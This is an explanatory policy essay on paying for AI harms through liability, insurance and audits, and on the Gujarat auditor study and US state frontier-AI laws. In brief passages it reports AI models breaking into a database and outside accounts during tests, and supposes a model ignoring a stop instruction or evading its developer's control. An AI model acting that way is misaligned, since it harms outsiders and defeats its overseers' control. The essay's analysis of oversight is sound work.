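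Strict liability avoids part of this difficulty, because the victim does not have to prove that the developer was careless. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) nevertheless prefers negligence as the main basis for claims against AI developers, because it takes more account of benefits to outsiders. Suppose a carefully built model would earn its developer $20 million, bring outsiders $100 million in benefits and do them $60 million in harm. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $40 million by releasing the model, so society would miss a net gain of $60 million. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing and would release it.

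The drawback is that the victims would then bear the $60 million themselves. Even when the developer had been careless, they would have to prove it, and most of the evidence would be inside the company. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts borrow a rule from product liability. If a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, a jury could hear the case without further proof of carelessness. The rule could help a company whose database a model broke into during a test, as happened in 2026. Ramakrishnan would also let people recover money for some purely financial or emotional injuries.

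Victims also need to know whom to sue. In early cases such as *Raine v. OpenAI*, families allege that a chatbot contributed to a relative's suicide, and they can point to the conversations. But someone who lost money to a scam that used a cloned voice may not know which company's software produced the voice.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way around the judgment-proof problem. Since nobody can collect full damages after a catastrophe, he would have courts make developers pay some of the money earlier, as punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. He would combine this with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

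Suppose a model ignores an instruction to stop and causes $10 million of damage. Experts believe that one such incident in 1,000 would become a disaster costing $100 billion, and the company owns $10 billion. The remaining $90 billion would go unpaid. The court would therefore add a thousandth of that amount to the award:

*$10 million + $90 billion / 1,000 = $100 million*

A developer that expected such awards would have a reason to prevent small incidents that could have been much worse, and it would still be solvent when it had to pay.

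The proposal works only if a court can estimate how often a small incident would turn into a disaster. The punitive part would be $900 million if the right figure were one in 100 and $9 million if it were one in 10,000. Expert witnesses' estimates could differ by more than a factor of 100. Some catastrophes might also happen without a smaller incident first, so a court would have no case to decide beforehand.

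American constitutional law is another obstacle. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be acceptable, and ruled in 2007 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case. An award of $90 million on top of $10 million might just pass the 2003 test, but $900 million almost certainly would not. Weil's awards would also concern people who had not been injured. Legislators might be able to write a law more likely to survive a constitutional challenge, but they would still need the missing probability.

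Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence challenges the strict liability half of the plan. A developer that must pay for every harm, but cannot charge outsiders for the benefits they receive, already has a reason to withhold a useful model. Making it also pay for disasters that did not happen strengthens that reason. Weil's supporters can reply that negligence leaves the public bearing the risk of a catastrophe without compensation. The dispute is partly about the size of the outside benefits and the catastrophic risks, which neither side can measure.

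### Why insurers hesitate

Insurance could solve part of the judgment-proof problem. If the law required developers to buy cover, victims could collect from the insurer, and a developer with better safeguards might pay a lower premium. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives an example from commercial property, where owners in areas prone to natural disasters responded to rising premiums by installing new roofs and making other improvements to get better terms.

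To set a premium, an insurer needs records of past losses. Suppose it has tracked 100 companies for a year, and one had an AI accident costing $1 million. Its best estimate of the risk is 1 percent a year, but the true figure could plausibly be from 0.03 to 5.4 percent, so a fair premium could be as low as $300 or as high as $54,000. More years of records would normally narrow that range, but by then the companies would be using different models.

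The insurer also needs losses that do not all happen at once, as they could for the banks that shared one model. Suppose it insures 10,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million. If the accidents are independent, a premium of $13,000 per company covers the claims in nearly every year. If every company has an accident in the same year, the claims come to $10 billion, or 77 years of premiums.

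The insurer could ask investors to put up the $10 billion in advance. If they wanted an extra 5 percent a year for the risk, that would add $50,000 to each company's premium, five times the expected loss. Moreira Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. The disaster has to be easy to verify, such as an outage lasting a certain number of hours, and the payout may not match what the insurer owes.

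Moreira Tomei and colleagues give three reasons why AI is hard to insure. Insurers cannot easily inspect the inner workings of a model, many industries build on the same few models, and courts have not settled who is liable. Because a liability insurer pays what a court orders its customer to pay, unsettled law makes the insurer's costs hard to predict.

In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Guerreiro and colleagues think these requests reflect both uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. An exclusion leaves the cost with the company that uses AI, which may make it more careful. But a small company may be unable to pay, leaving injured outsiders without compensation.

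Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has guaranteed the performance of AI products since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began to offer policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for companies that face claims because an AI tool performed worse than expected. An insurer can test such a tool before pricing the policy. If a shop's chatbot goes from answering correctly 95 percent of the time to 85 percent, the insurer and the shop can both see that it has got worse. A general-purpose model has no single score of this kind, and a policy that covers a shop's chatbot does not compensate the victims of a criminal who used the same underlying model.

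Compulsory insurance would not remove these difficulties. An insurer that cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one has to charge them the same, so neither can lower its premium by being careful. Policies also have limits. If a policy pays up to $1 billion and an accident causes $100 billion of harm, the victims have to seek the other $99 billion from the developer, and they cannot recover more than it has.

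### The evidence inside the company

A tax official needs to know how much harm to expect from a model. A judge needs to know what the developer knew and could have done, and an insurer needs to know how often a model fails and which policyholders would suffer failures at the same time. Much of the best evidence stays inside the company that developed the model, which puts outsiders at a disadvantage, though the developer may also be wrong about its own model.

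Liability can widen that gap. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Suppose an engineer suspects that a model can help people make a poison. If the company confirms this with a test, a victim's lawyer may later use the report to show that the company knew. Without the test, the lawyer has less evidence. A court can treat the failure to investigate as carelessness, but only if somebody can show that a reasonable company would have investigated.

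Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying because society relies heavily on developers to discover the dangers. He concludes that liability is not enough, and wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to make developers investigate and reduce the risks properly before anyone has a reason to sue.

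## Why do uncertain harms to outsiders raise the demand for audit?

Paying for an audit makes sense only if the result could change a decision. Suppose a new model would bring $10 million in benefits, but there is a 10 percent chance that it has a flaw that would do $60 million of harm to outsiders. Without the flaw, it would do no harm. These numbers are invented. Releasing the model without checking is worth, on average:

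*$10 million − 10% × $60 million = $4 million*

A perfect audit would catch every flawed model and keep it off the market. Society would receive $10 million in nine cases out of ten and nothing in the tenth, an average of $9 million. The audit is therefore worth $5 million, minus its cost. An audit that caught half of the flawed models and never raised a false alarm would raise the average to $6.5 million, making it worth $2.5 million. If it also wrongly blocked more than 28 percent of the harmless models, society would do better without it.

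If the model were instead certain to do $6 million of harm, releasing it would still be worth $4 million. But the audit would be worth nothing, because everyone would already know how much harm the model would do and still want it released.

| Harm | Chance of harm | Value of releasing without an audit | Value of a perfect audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6m | 100% | $4m | $0 |
| $12m | 50% | $4m | $1m |
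| $60m | 10% | $4m | $5m |
| $600m | 1% | $4m | $5.9m |

The expected harm is $6 million in every row, so a tax equal to it would be the same for all four models. The audit becomes more valuable as the harm becomes rarer and larger, because it prevents the few very harmful releases and allows nearly all the good ones.

People can want an audit without agreeing on the risk. In the example with $60 million of harm, a perfect audit is worth something to anyone who isn't already certain whether the harm will occur. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 1 percent would pay up to $500,000 for the audit. Someone who puts it at 50 percent wouldn't release the model without an audit, but would pay up to $5 million for one because there is an even chance it would show that the model is safe to release.

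### A developer with no reason to ask

Now suppose the developer receives the whole $10 million but expects to pay only 5 percent of any harm. Even if it knew the model had the flaw, it would pay $3 million and keep $7 million. It would release the model whatever the audit found, so the audit is worth nothing to it.

A bad audit result could change the developer's decision only if the developer bore more than one-sixth of the harm. If it bore 30 percent, it would pay up to $800,000 for an audit worth $5 million to society. The audit is valuable to society because the harm is uncertain, but the developer has less reason to buy it because outsiders bear much of that harm.

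Requiring a developer to buy an audit would not be enough if the developer could ignore the result, because it would still release the flawed model. Someone else has to be able to stop the release, or the developer has to give up the choice beforehand. Stein and colleagues recommend both approaches, with regulators connecting audit results to enforcement and developers committing in advance to specific actions if a model reaches a certain result.

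### Lessons from nine other industries

Governments also have to decide how much auditing to do themselves. Stein and colleagues studied nine existing audit regimes. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities ratings, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

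The researchers rated each industry low, medium or high on seven factors that might explain who does the auditing. They could not observe most of these factors directly, so they used substitutes.

| Factor | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Risk uncertainty | The length of international technical standards, and the share still in development |
| Potential harm to outsiders | The likelihood and impact of a related event in the UK's National Risk Register |
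| Cost of verification | How invasive the tests are, from checks on paper to experiments in real use |
| Sensitivity of information | How strictly the government restricts access to information about the product |
| Market concentration | The Herfindahl index, which is higher when a few firms dominate |
| Specialized skill | The salary for a comparable job |
| Public attention | The number of Google News results over five years |

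The first four factors make up what Stein and colleagues call criticality. They argue that a critical audit needs an independent auditor, even if that makes it slower and more expensive. When a poorly understood risk could seriously harm outsiders, a lenient auditor can do a great deal of damage. If the evidence is secret or hard to check, nobody else is likely to notice the auditor's mistakes.

They compared the industries by scoring low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and averaging the scores. They also ranked the industries by the share of auditing that public bodies do. The last column of the next table averages their ratings for only the four criticality factors.

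| Audit regime | Rank by public involvement | Average of all factors | Average of the criticality factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 1 | 2.66 | 2.5 |
| Aircraft | 2 | 2.43 | 2.5 |
| Medical software | 3 | 2.29 | 2.25 |
| Large online platforms | 4 | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| Defence contractors' cybersecurity | 5 | 1.86 | 1.75 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 6 | 1.86 | 2.0 |
| Radio devices | 7 | 1.43 | 1.75 |
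| Company accounts | 8 | 1.43 | 1.5 |
| Securities ratings | 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Advanced AI | Not ranked | 1.7 to 2.86 | 1.5 to 3.0 |

Public bodies do more of the auditing in industries with higher scores. Officials develop the rules for aircraft, collect evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials check the auditors. (The 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity leaves out one rating. With all seven, the average is 2.57.)

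Advanced AI could fall almost anywhere in the table, from about as critical as company accounting to more critical than nuclear cybersecurity. A third of that gap comes from the dispute over how much harm AI could do to outsiders, which Stein and colleagues rate as either low or high. Another third comes from the sensitivity of the information, which depends largely on the audit. Leaking details of how to get a model to help with a weapon would be dangerous, unlike leaking its score on a school mathematics test.

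### Who should audit what

Because of such differences, Stein and colleagues recommend choosing an auditor separately for each kind of audit. They first ask whether the audit is critical. If it is, a public body should do it or appoint the auditor. If not, efficiency matters more, and the government should ask who already has the staff, skills and access or could acquire them most cheaply. A large number of audits favours private firms, which can expand faster than a government office. Depending on the answers, the suitable auditor may be a public body, a private firm that it appoints, a private firm that the developer hires, or the developer's own staff.

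For advanced AI, they conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in testing for critical dangers, especially when the tests require secret information or access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could check a company's risk management, much of its security, and the results of standard tests that use only the model's answers. A private firm might also run a test designed by a government institute, which could then judge the results.

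Stein and colleagues estimated how many public auditors AI would need from the number other industries have per dollar of revenue. American aviation has about 1,820 for a $63 billion market, or 29 per billion dollars. At that rate, the American AI industry, which was worth $25 billion in 2024, would need about 720. The rate for medical devices gives about 160, and the rate for company accounts gives fewer than 30. The rate for nuclear cybersecurity gives 1,250 to 2,000, but that range is scaled up from a staff of only about 40. If AI remains highly critical and a few firms continue to dominate it, they expect a country like the United States to need hundreds of public auditors.

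They also asked 11 specialists how much work it would take to audit a single model. If criticality is high, four demanding kinds of test would each occupy 10 to 100 people for a month. These include experts' attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour and studies of how people use the model. Judging the results would occupy another 3 to 20 people for a month. The total is 43 to 420 person-months, or about 4 to 35 people working for a year. A public body that audited ten models a year this way would need 36 to 350 people, so the two methods give roughly similar estimates.

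### How far to trust the scores

Some of the substitute measures are crude. Stein and colleagues used the risk of an accident involving dangerous goods to represent the harm that faulty medical software could do. They rated this harm as high, although their own rules rate an event with a limited impact and a likelihood of 1 to 5 percent as low. They rated uncertainty about radio devices as low, although the standards run to about 5,000 pages and their rules reserve that rating for fewer than 2,000. Correcting the harm rating for medical software to low would give it a criticality of 1.75, and correcting the uncertainty rating for radio devices to medium would give them 2.0. Radio devices would then look more critical, even though public bodies do much more of the auditing for medical software.

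The length of a standard is also an ambiguous sign of uncertainty. Engineers may write 5,000 pages because they understand a risk poorly or because they know a lot about it.

Averaging causes a different problem, because low ratings on other factors can offset a high rating for catastrophic harm. An industry that scored 3 for harm to outsiders and 1 for everything else would have a criticality of 1.5, the same as company accounting, but a regulator should not treat the two alike. The regulator could avoid this by calling an audit critical whenever the potential harm is extreme, whatever the other ratings.

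With only nine industries, a few different ratings could change the pattern, and history or politics may explain part of it. The study also describes who does the auditing but doesn't measure how well they do it. Private auditors check American companies' accounts, for example, but Stein and colleagues mention that financial auditors withheld information in the Enron scandal. A government that copied the accounting regime might therefore repeat its failures.

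These weaknesses make the exact scores unreliable, but they do not explain why the range for AI is so wide. The researchers could not tell whether AI's risks to outsiders were low or catastrophic, and in the opening example that kind of uncertainty makes an audit valuable. It also supports starting with thorough public audits. In fields such as aviation and medicine, public bodies used their access to learn about the risks and write clearer standards, and private auditors could then take over more of the work. If AI turned out to be more like accounting, a government could likewise hand over more of the work to private auditors. Starting with light private audits would make it harder to discover that AI was more like nuclear power.

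### Who else might demand an audit?

A regulator is the most direct source of the missing demand, because the law can give it the power to require an audit and act on the result. Relying on companies to report their own problems is a weak substitute. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. It also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the law requires.

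Business customers can demand audits too. Moreira Tomei and colleagues describe uncertainty about AI's risks as a major barrier to companies adopting it, and use a standard formula for what a risky investment is worth to a cautious buyer:

*risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X)*

Here *E(X)* is the expected return, *σ(X)* is its standard deviation, which measures how widely the return could vary, and *λ* is how much the buyer dislikes that variation. Suppose a hospital with a *λ* of 1 expects to save $5 million with an AI tool, with a standard deviation of $4 million. The tool is worth $1 million to the hospital. If an audit reduced the standard deviation to $2 million without changing the expected saving, the tool would be worth $3 million, so the hospital would pay up to $2 million for the audit.

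However, the return in this formula is the buyer's own, and Moreira Tomei and colleagues point out that it does not include external costs unless someone adds them. The hospital has good reason to check whether the tool leaks patients' records, since a leak could lead to lost patients and lawsuits, and that check would also protect the patients. But it gains nothing from learning that the underlying model could help a stranger make a weapon. Some AI providers also promise to cover customers' legal costs without limit in order to keep selling, which gives those customers less reason to ask for an audit.

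Insurers can require an audit before they agree to cover a company. Cyber insurers already charge less to firms with good security and may refuse to insure firms with poor security. But an insurer cares about harm to outsiders only when its customer would have to pay for it, and some insurers are trying to exclude AI claims altogether. Similarly, investors who investigate a company before buying shares care about harm to outsiders only when it could reduce the value of those shares.

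Private demand is therefore likely to produce audits of reliability, privacy and security. These protect many outsiders, but a government would still have to pay, or make developers pay, for most audits of dangers that no customer or insurer expects to bear.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the developer for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court had required many highly polluting plants there to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the state regulator.

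The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of them followed new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements without warning the plant. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

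Engineers also rechecked some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the engineers put the figure at 59 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with only 19 percent of the engineers' readings.

| Readings above the legal limit, all pollutants | Auditors' reports | Rechecks |
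|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 16% | 44% |
| New rules | 33% | 39% |

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so at least part of the improvement came from the incentives, not from better auditors joining the scheme.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28 percent. Accurate reports could reduce pollution because the regulator used its powers. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the sample.

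Under the old rules, auditors reported about 35 percent as many readings above the limit as the rechecks found, compared with about 86 percent under the new rules. In the opening example, an AI audit that caught 35 percent of flawed models would be worth $1.75 million, and one that caught 86 percent would be worth $4.3 million.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the random assignment, the central fund, the rechecks or the higher pay. They caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. AI differs in at least two important ways. Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant and standard ways to measure it, so an engineer could repeat an auditor's work within a couple of weeks. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. If there were only three qualified AI auditors, random assignment would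 give a developer a one in three chance of getting the same auditor again, and that auditor might still hesitate to offend the developer.

The central fund seems the easiest part of the reform to transfer. A government could charge every large developer a fee and pay the auditors itself. Gujarat extended the reforms to the whole state in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors at random, so officials cannot choose who audits a plant either.

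### Paying auditors when they find nothing

Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, show that paying auditors a bonus for each danger they find can fail to keep AI companies careful. In their model, auditors choose whether to invest in good tests, and companies observe that choice before deciding how careful to be. If a company is careful whenever its auditor has good tests, the auditor finds nothing, earns no bonus and can't recover the cost of the tests. The auditor then stops investing, and companies become careless again.

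Bova et al. recommend paying auditors every time unless later evidence shows that they missed something they should have found. Suppose careful work costs an auditor $1 million. A careless auditor spends nothing, and its client takes advantage by cutting corners. Let *F* be the fee in millions of dollars and *d* the chance that the government later discovers the failure and withholds the fee. Careful work is the better choice for the auditor if:

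*F − 1 > F(1 − d), or F × d > 1*

If the government discovers half of the failures, a fee of more than $2 million is enough. If it discovers 20 percent, the fee has to exceed $5 million. The government can save money on fees by checking more audits, but it cannot leave everything to the auditors.

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. The benefits of these incentives weaken when there are only about ten companies, which is a serious limitation because a few developers dominate advanced AI. The incentives can also slow companies down unnecessarily when the real danger is small.

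### Audit as ritual

The regulator learned very little from the hundreds of reports produced under Gujarat's old system. The British accounting scholar Michael Power describes a similar problem in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, which covers the explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, including in hospitals, teaching and technology. Power worries that auditors often examine an organisation's procedures instead of its work, and that the organisation learns to produce the records they want to see. In his view, people are then reassured without anyone having found out whether the work is any good.

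A company about to release a dangerous AI model could easily pass an audit that checks only its procedures. The auditor would confirm that the company has a safety committee, that the committee met four times and that someone signed the risk assessment.

An empty audit can be worse than none. In the opening example, suppose the government would require precautions if there were no audit. These would cost $1 million and halve the expected harm from $6 million to $3 million, making the release worth $6 million. If the government dropped the precautions because of a clean report, the value would fall to $4 million, so the audit would have cost society $2 million plus its fee.

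Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, disputes Power's idea but begins by acknowledging its extraordinary success. The Gujarat experiment supports part of the idea, because the old audits were close to ritual. But after the incentives changed, audits of the same plants and pollutants by the same firms produced much better information. That suggests empty audits often result from bad design rather than from auditing itself. A regulator can look for signs of ritual, such as fees too low to cover the tests, results that cluster just inside a limit, or auditors who never fail anyone. It can also have someone repeat a sample of the audit work.

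### Harms that no auditor could foresee

Howell argues that regulators cannot prevent harms they cannot foresee, which leads to a more fundamental objection. An auditor who checks a company against a list of known risks will miss any that are not on it, and the company may have delayed a useful product for little benefit. Howell thinks risk management suits older, rule-based AI, whose designers aimed for precision, but not generative AI, which adapts and produces endlessly varied output. Howell favours compensation for victims, rules for specific uses and insurance against uncertain outcomes.

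This objection shows that uncertainty makes an audit valuable only if the audit can reduce it. If no available test could reveal the flaw in the opening example, even the best possible audit would be worth nothing, however large the harm might be. A government that ordered another audit for every new fear would waste money on questions that auditors cannot answer.

But few people claim that all of AI's harms are unforeseeable. Evaluators can already test for some dangers, such as help with finding software flaws. Howell's argument therefore lowers the value of an audit but doesn't reduce it to zero. If auditors could foresee half of the flaws in the example and always missed the other half, the audit would still be worth $2.5 million.

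Courts and insurers also depend on evidence from inside the company, so compensation and insurance do not remove the need for audit. An auditor's report may be the only account of that evidence that the company did not write.

Bova et al. partly answer the worry about overregulation. In their model, when the size of the risk is uncertain, private auditors with the right incentives reduce danger with less unnecessary delay than a government that regulates AI companies directly. However, their good auditors have a fixed chance of detecting unsafe behaviour, which assumes that somebody knows what unsafe behaviour looks like. The result therefore helps with risks of unknown size, but not with harms that nobody has imagined.

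An auditor can still examine how a company would respond to a harm that nobody has foreseen. Suppose the auditor asks a provider, without warning, to show that it can withdraw a model from every customer within a day. If this takes three weeks, the regulator learns that any harm the model does could continue for weeks after the provider tries to stop it.

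## What do audits now cover, and what can they not show?

An auditor can find out whether an AI company kept its promises and can test some of what its models do, but cannot certify that every later use of a general-purpose model will be harmless. In the United States, AI companies are not yet legally required to hire outside auditors. Illinois will require annual audits from January 2028, mainly to check whether a company follows the state's law and its own safety plan.

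### The laws so far

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold for heavier duties under the EU AI Act. The strictest rules are for developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents.

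Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
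| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York was almost the first to require audits. The version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 required an annual independent audit and banned large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

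Illinois bars the company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did under the rules that produced so many false reports. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the job, but the company can forbid note-taking or insist that the auditor read documents on its premises. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Under the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a redacted copy also goes to the attorney general, who enforces the law.

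California took a different approach in September 2026. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes two laws. SB 813 sets up "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the SB 813 system as voluntary. The system may increase the number of competent auditors, but a company with something to hide can decline to use one.

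Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for assessing whether they manage systemic risks adequately, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*). They can give this job to their own staff or to outsiders. Internal auditors may see more than outsiders would, but they work for the company they are judging.

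Federal law could still replace the state rules. In March 2026, the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley. In June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that federal bills have also proposed outside assessment. Illinois would accept a federal rule in place of its own, but under the Senate's text, only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. If Congress overrode the state laws without requiring independent audits, the Illinois requirement could end before the first audit took place.

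### What counts as a catastrophic risk

All three state laws use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

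- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

An event therefore has to be large enough and of the right kind. The examples below are invented, and a court might interpret some borderline cases differently.

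| Event | Large enough? | Right kind? | Would a risk of this count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a biological weapon that kills 200 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model working unsupervised breaks into a company and destroys $20 million of data | No | Yes | No |
| Criminals closely supervise a model during a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property | Yes | No, because people are in control | Probably not |
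| A flaw in a shared model stops 1,000 banks from working and costs $100 billion | Possibly, depending on how much is property damage | No, because the model has only malfunctioned | Probably not |
| Criminals use cloned voices in 10,000 frauds of $1 million each | No, because each fraud is a separate incident | No, because people run the frauds | No |
| Users make fake sexual images of 5,000 women | No | No | No |

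The frauds cost $10 billion in total, ten times the threshold, but none of them counts. Most of the harm to outsiders that investigators have documented so far doesn't count either, including the $25 million theft from Arup. Other laws can deal with many of these cases, while lawsuits work worst when the damage exceeds what a developer owns. That is a good reason to give catastrophes their own law, but an audit under that law will provide little information about everyday harms.

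The word "foreseeable" narrows the definition further, because a developer may not be able to foresee a use that nobody has thought of. The laws also exclude information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained model, such as a frontier model). A developer therefore cannot excuse dangerous answers because a rival's model gives them too, and the baseline for marginal risk does not rise with each new model.

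The rules on reporting incidents also have gaps. Theft of a model's weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" if it results in death or injury. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone does not meet that test, although a warning might do the most good at that stage. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests injured nobody either, so they probably would not have qualified unless a model had also deceived the company in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe.

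### A company can comply and still be dangerous

The auditor in Illinois must say whether the company has "substantially complied" with the rules and describe any important departures from them. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the framework. But the company writes the framework and chooses its own danger thresholds.

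Suppose two companies test how many steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure a beginner can complete with a model's help. Company A promises extra safeguards if beginners complete at least 20 percent of the steps, and company B promises them at 80 percent. Beginners complete half the steps with either model. Company A adds the safeguards, company B does not, and both pass the audit because both followed their frameworks. A third company might have excellent safeguards but fail to publish a change to its framework within the required 30 days, and its auditor would report a violation.

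The audit could go somewhat further than checking these promises, because the part of the law it covers also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor may therefore have to check whether a company described its test results honestly. However, the ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that sincerely and reasonably underestimated a danger would not have broken it.

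The original New York law would have been harder to apply, because someone would have had to decide how likely a catastrophe was and how much risk was acceptable before enforcing its ban on unreasonable risk. Experts disagree about both. The current laws avoid that dispute but leave much of the decision to the developer.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends California's approach as a way to collect evidence for better rules later. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies can check the companies' claims. Published frameworks would at least let outsiders see if one company's threshold was four times as high as another's. The report acknowledges that California still needs stronger ways to assess models and more information about serious incidents.

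A compliance audit is useful in the same limited way. A bystander who reads that a company tests every model for hacking ability cannot check the claim. An auditor can confirm that the company ran the tests and released the version it tested, but the bystander would still not know whether the tests were good enough.

### A more ambitious design

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors check developers' claims and judge their systems and practices against outside standards. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and harms that develop between people and AI, such as emotional dependence. They judge that the California and New York laws fully cover only information security, while the EU code fully covers every kind except harms that develop between people and AI, which it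 partly covers.

They compared their four categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The categories covered every case except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did not cause very significant harm. This suggests the list is broad enough for the incidents people report. They deliberately left out slower changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, or a whole economy becoming more vulnerable to power cuts.

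#### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company. A public chatbot may have good safeguards while an internal research model has more access and fewer controls. One of the models that broke into outside accounts during Anthropic's tests was an internal research model, which an audit of Anthropic's public products would have missed. A company may also protect its public website well but store its model's weights carelessly, and anyone who stole them could run the model without any of the safeguards.

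Auditors therefore need to examine models, computing hardware and management together. Hardware records can reveal projects that nobody has mentioned. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips and runs them for 30 days:

*100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million chip-hours*

If the records account for only 65 million of the 72 million chip-hours, 7 million are missing. Repairs and idle time might explain the gap, but an auditor would want to know what the chips were doing. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, the missing hours would be enough for about 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training computation that can trigger the EU's heavier duties.

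#### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of an audit know how much to rely on it. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
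| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Internal records, staff interviews and some of the model's inner workings | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, hidden training, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models and records, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

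A level 1 audit relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's tests and check that the tested model was the one customers were using. Level 4 draws on the verification of arms control treaties and is based on the assumption that a rich, determined company might try to cheat.

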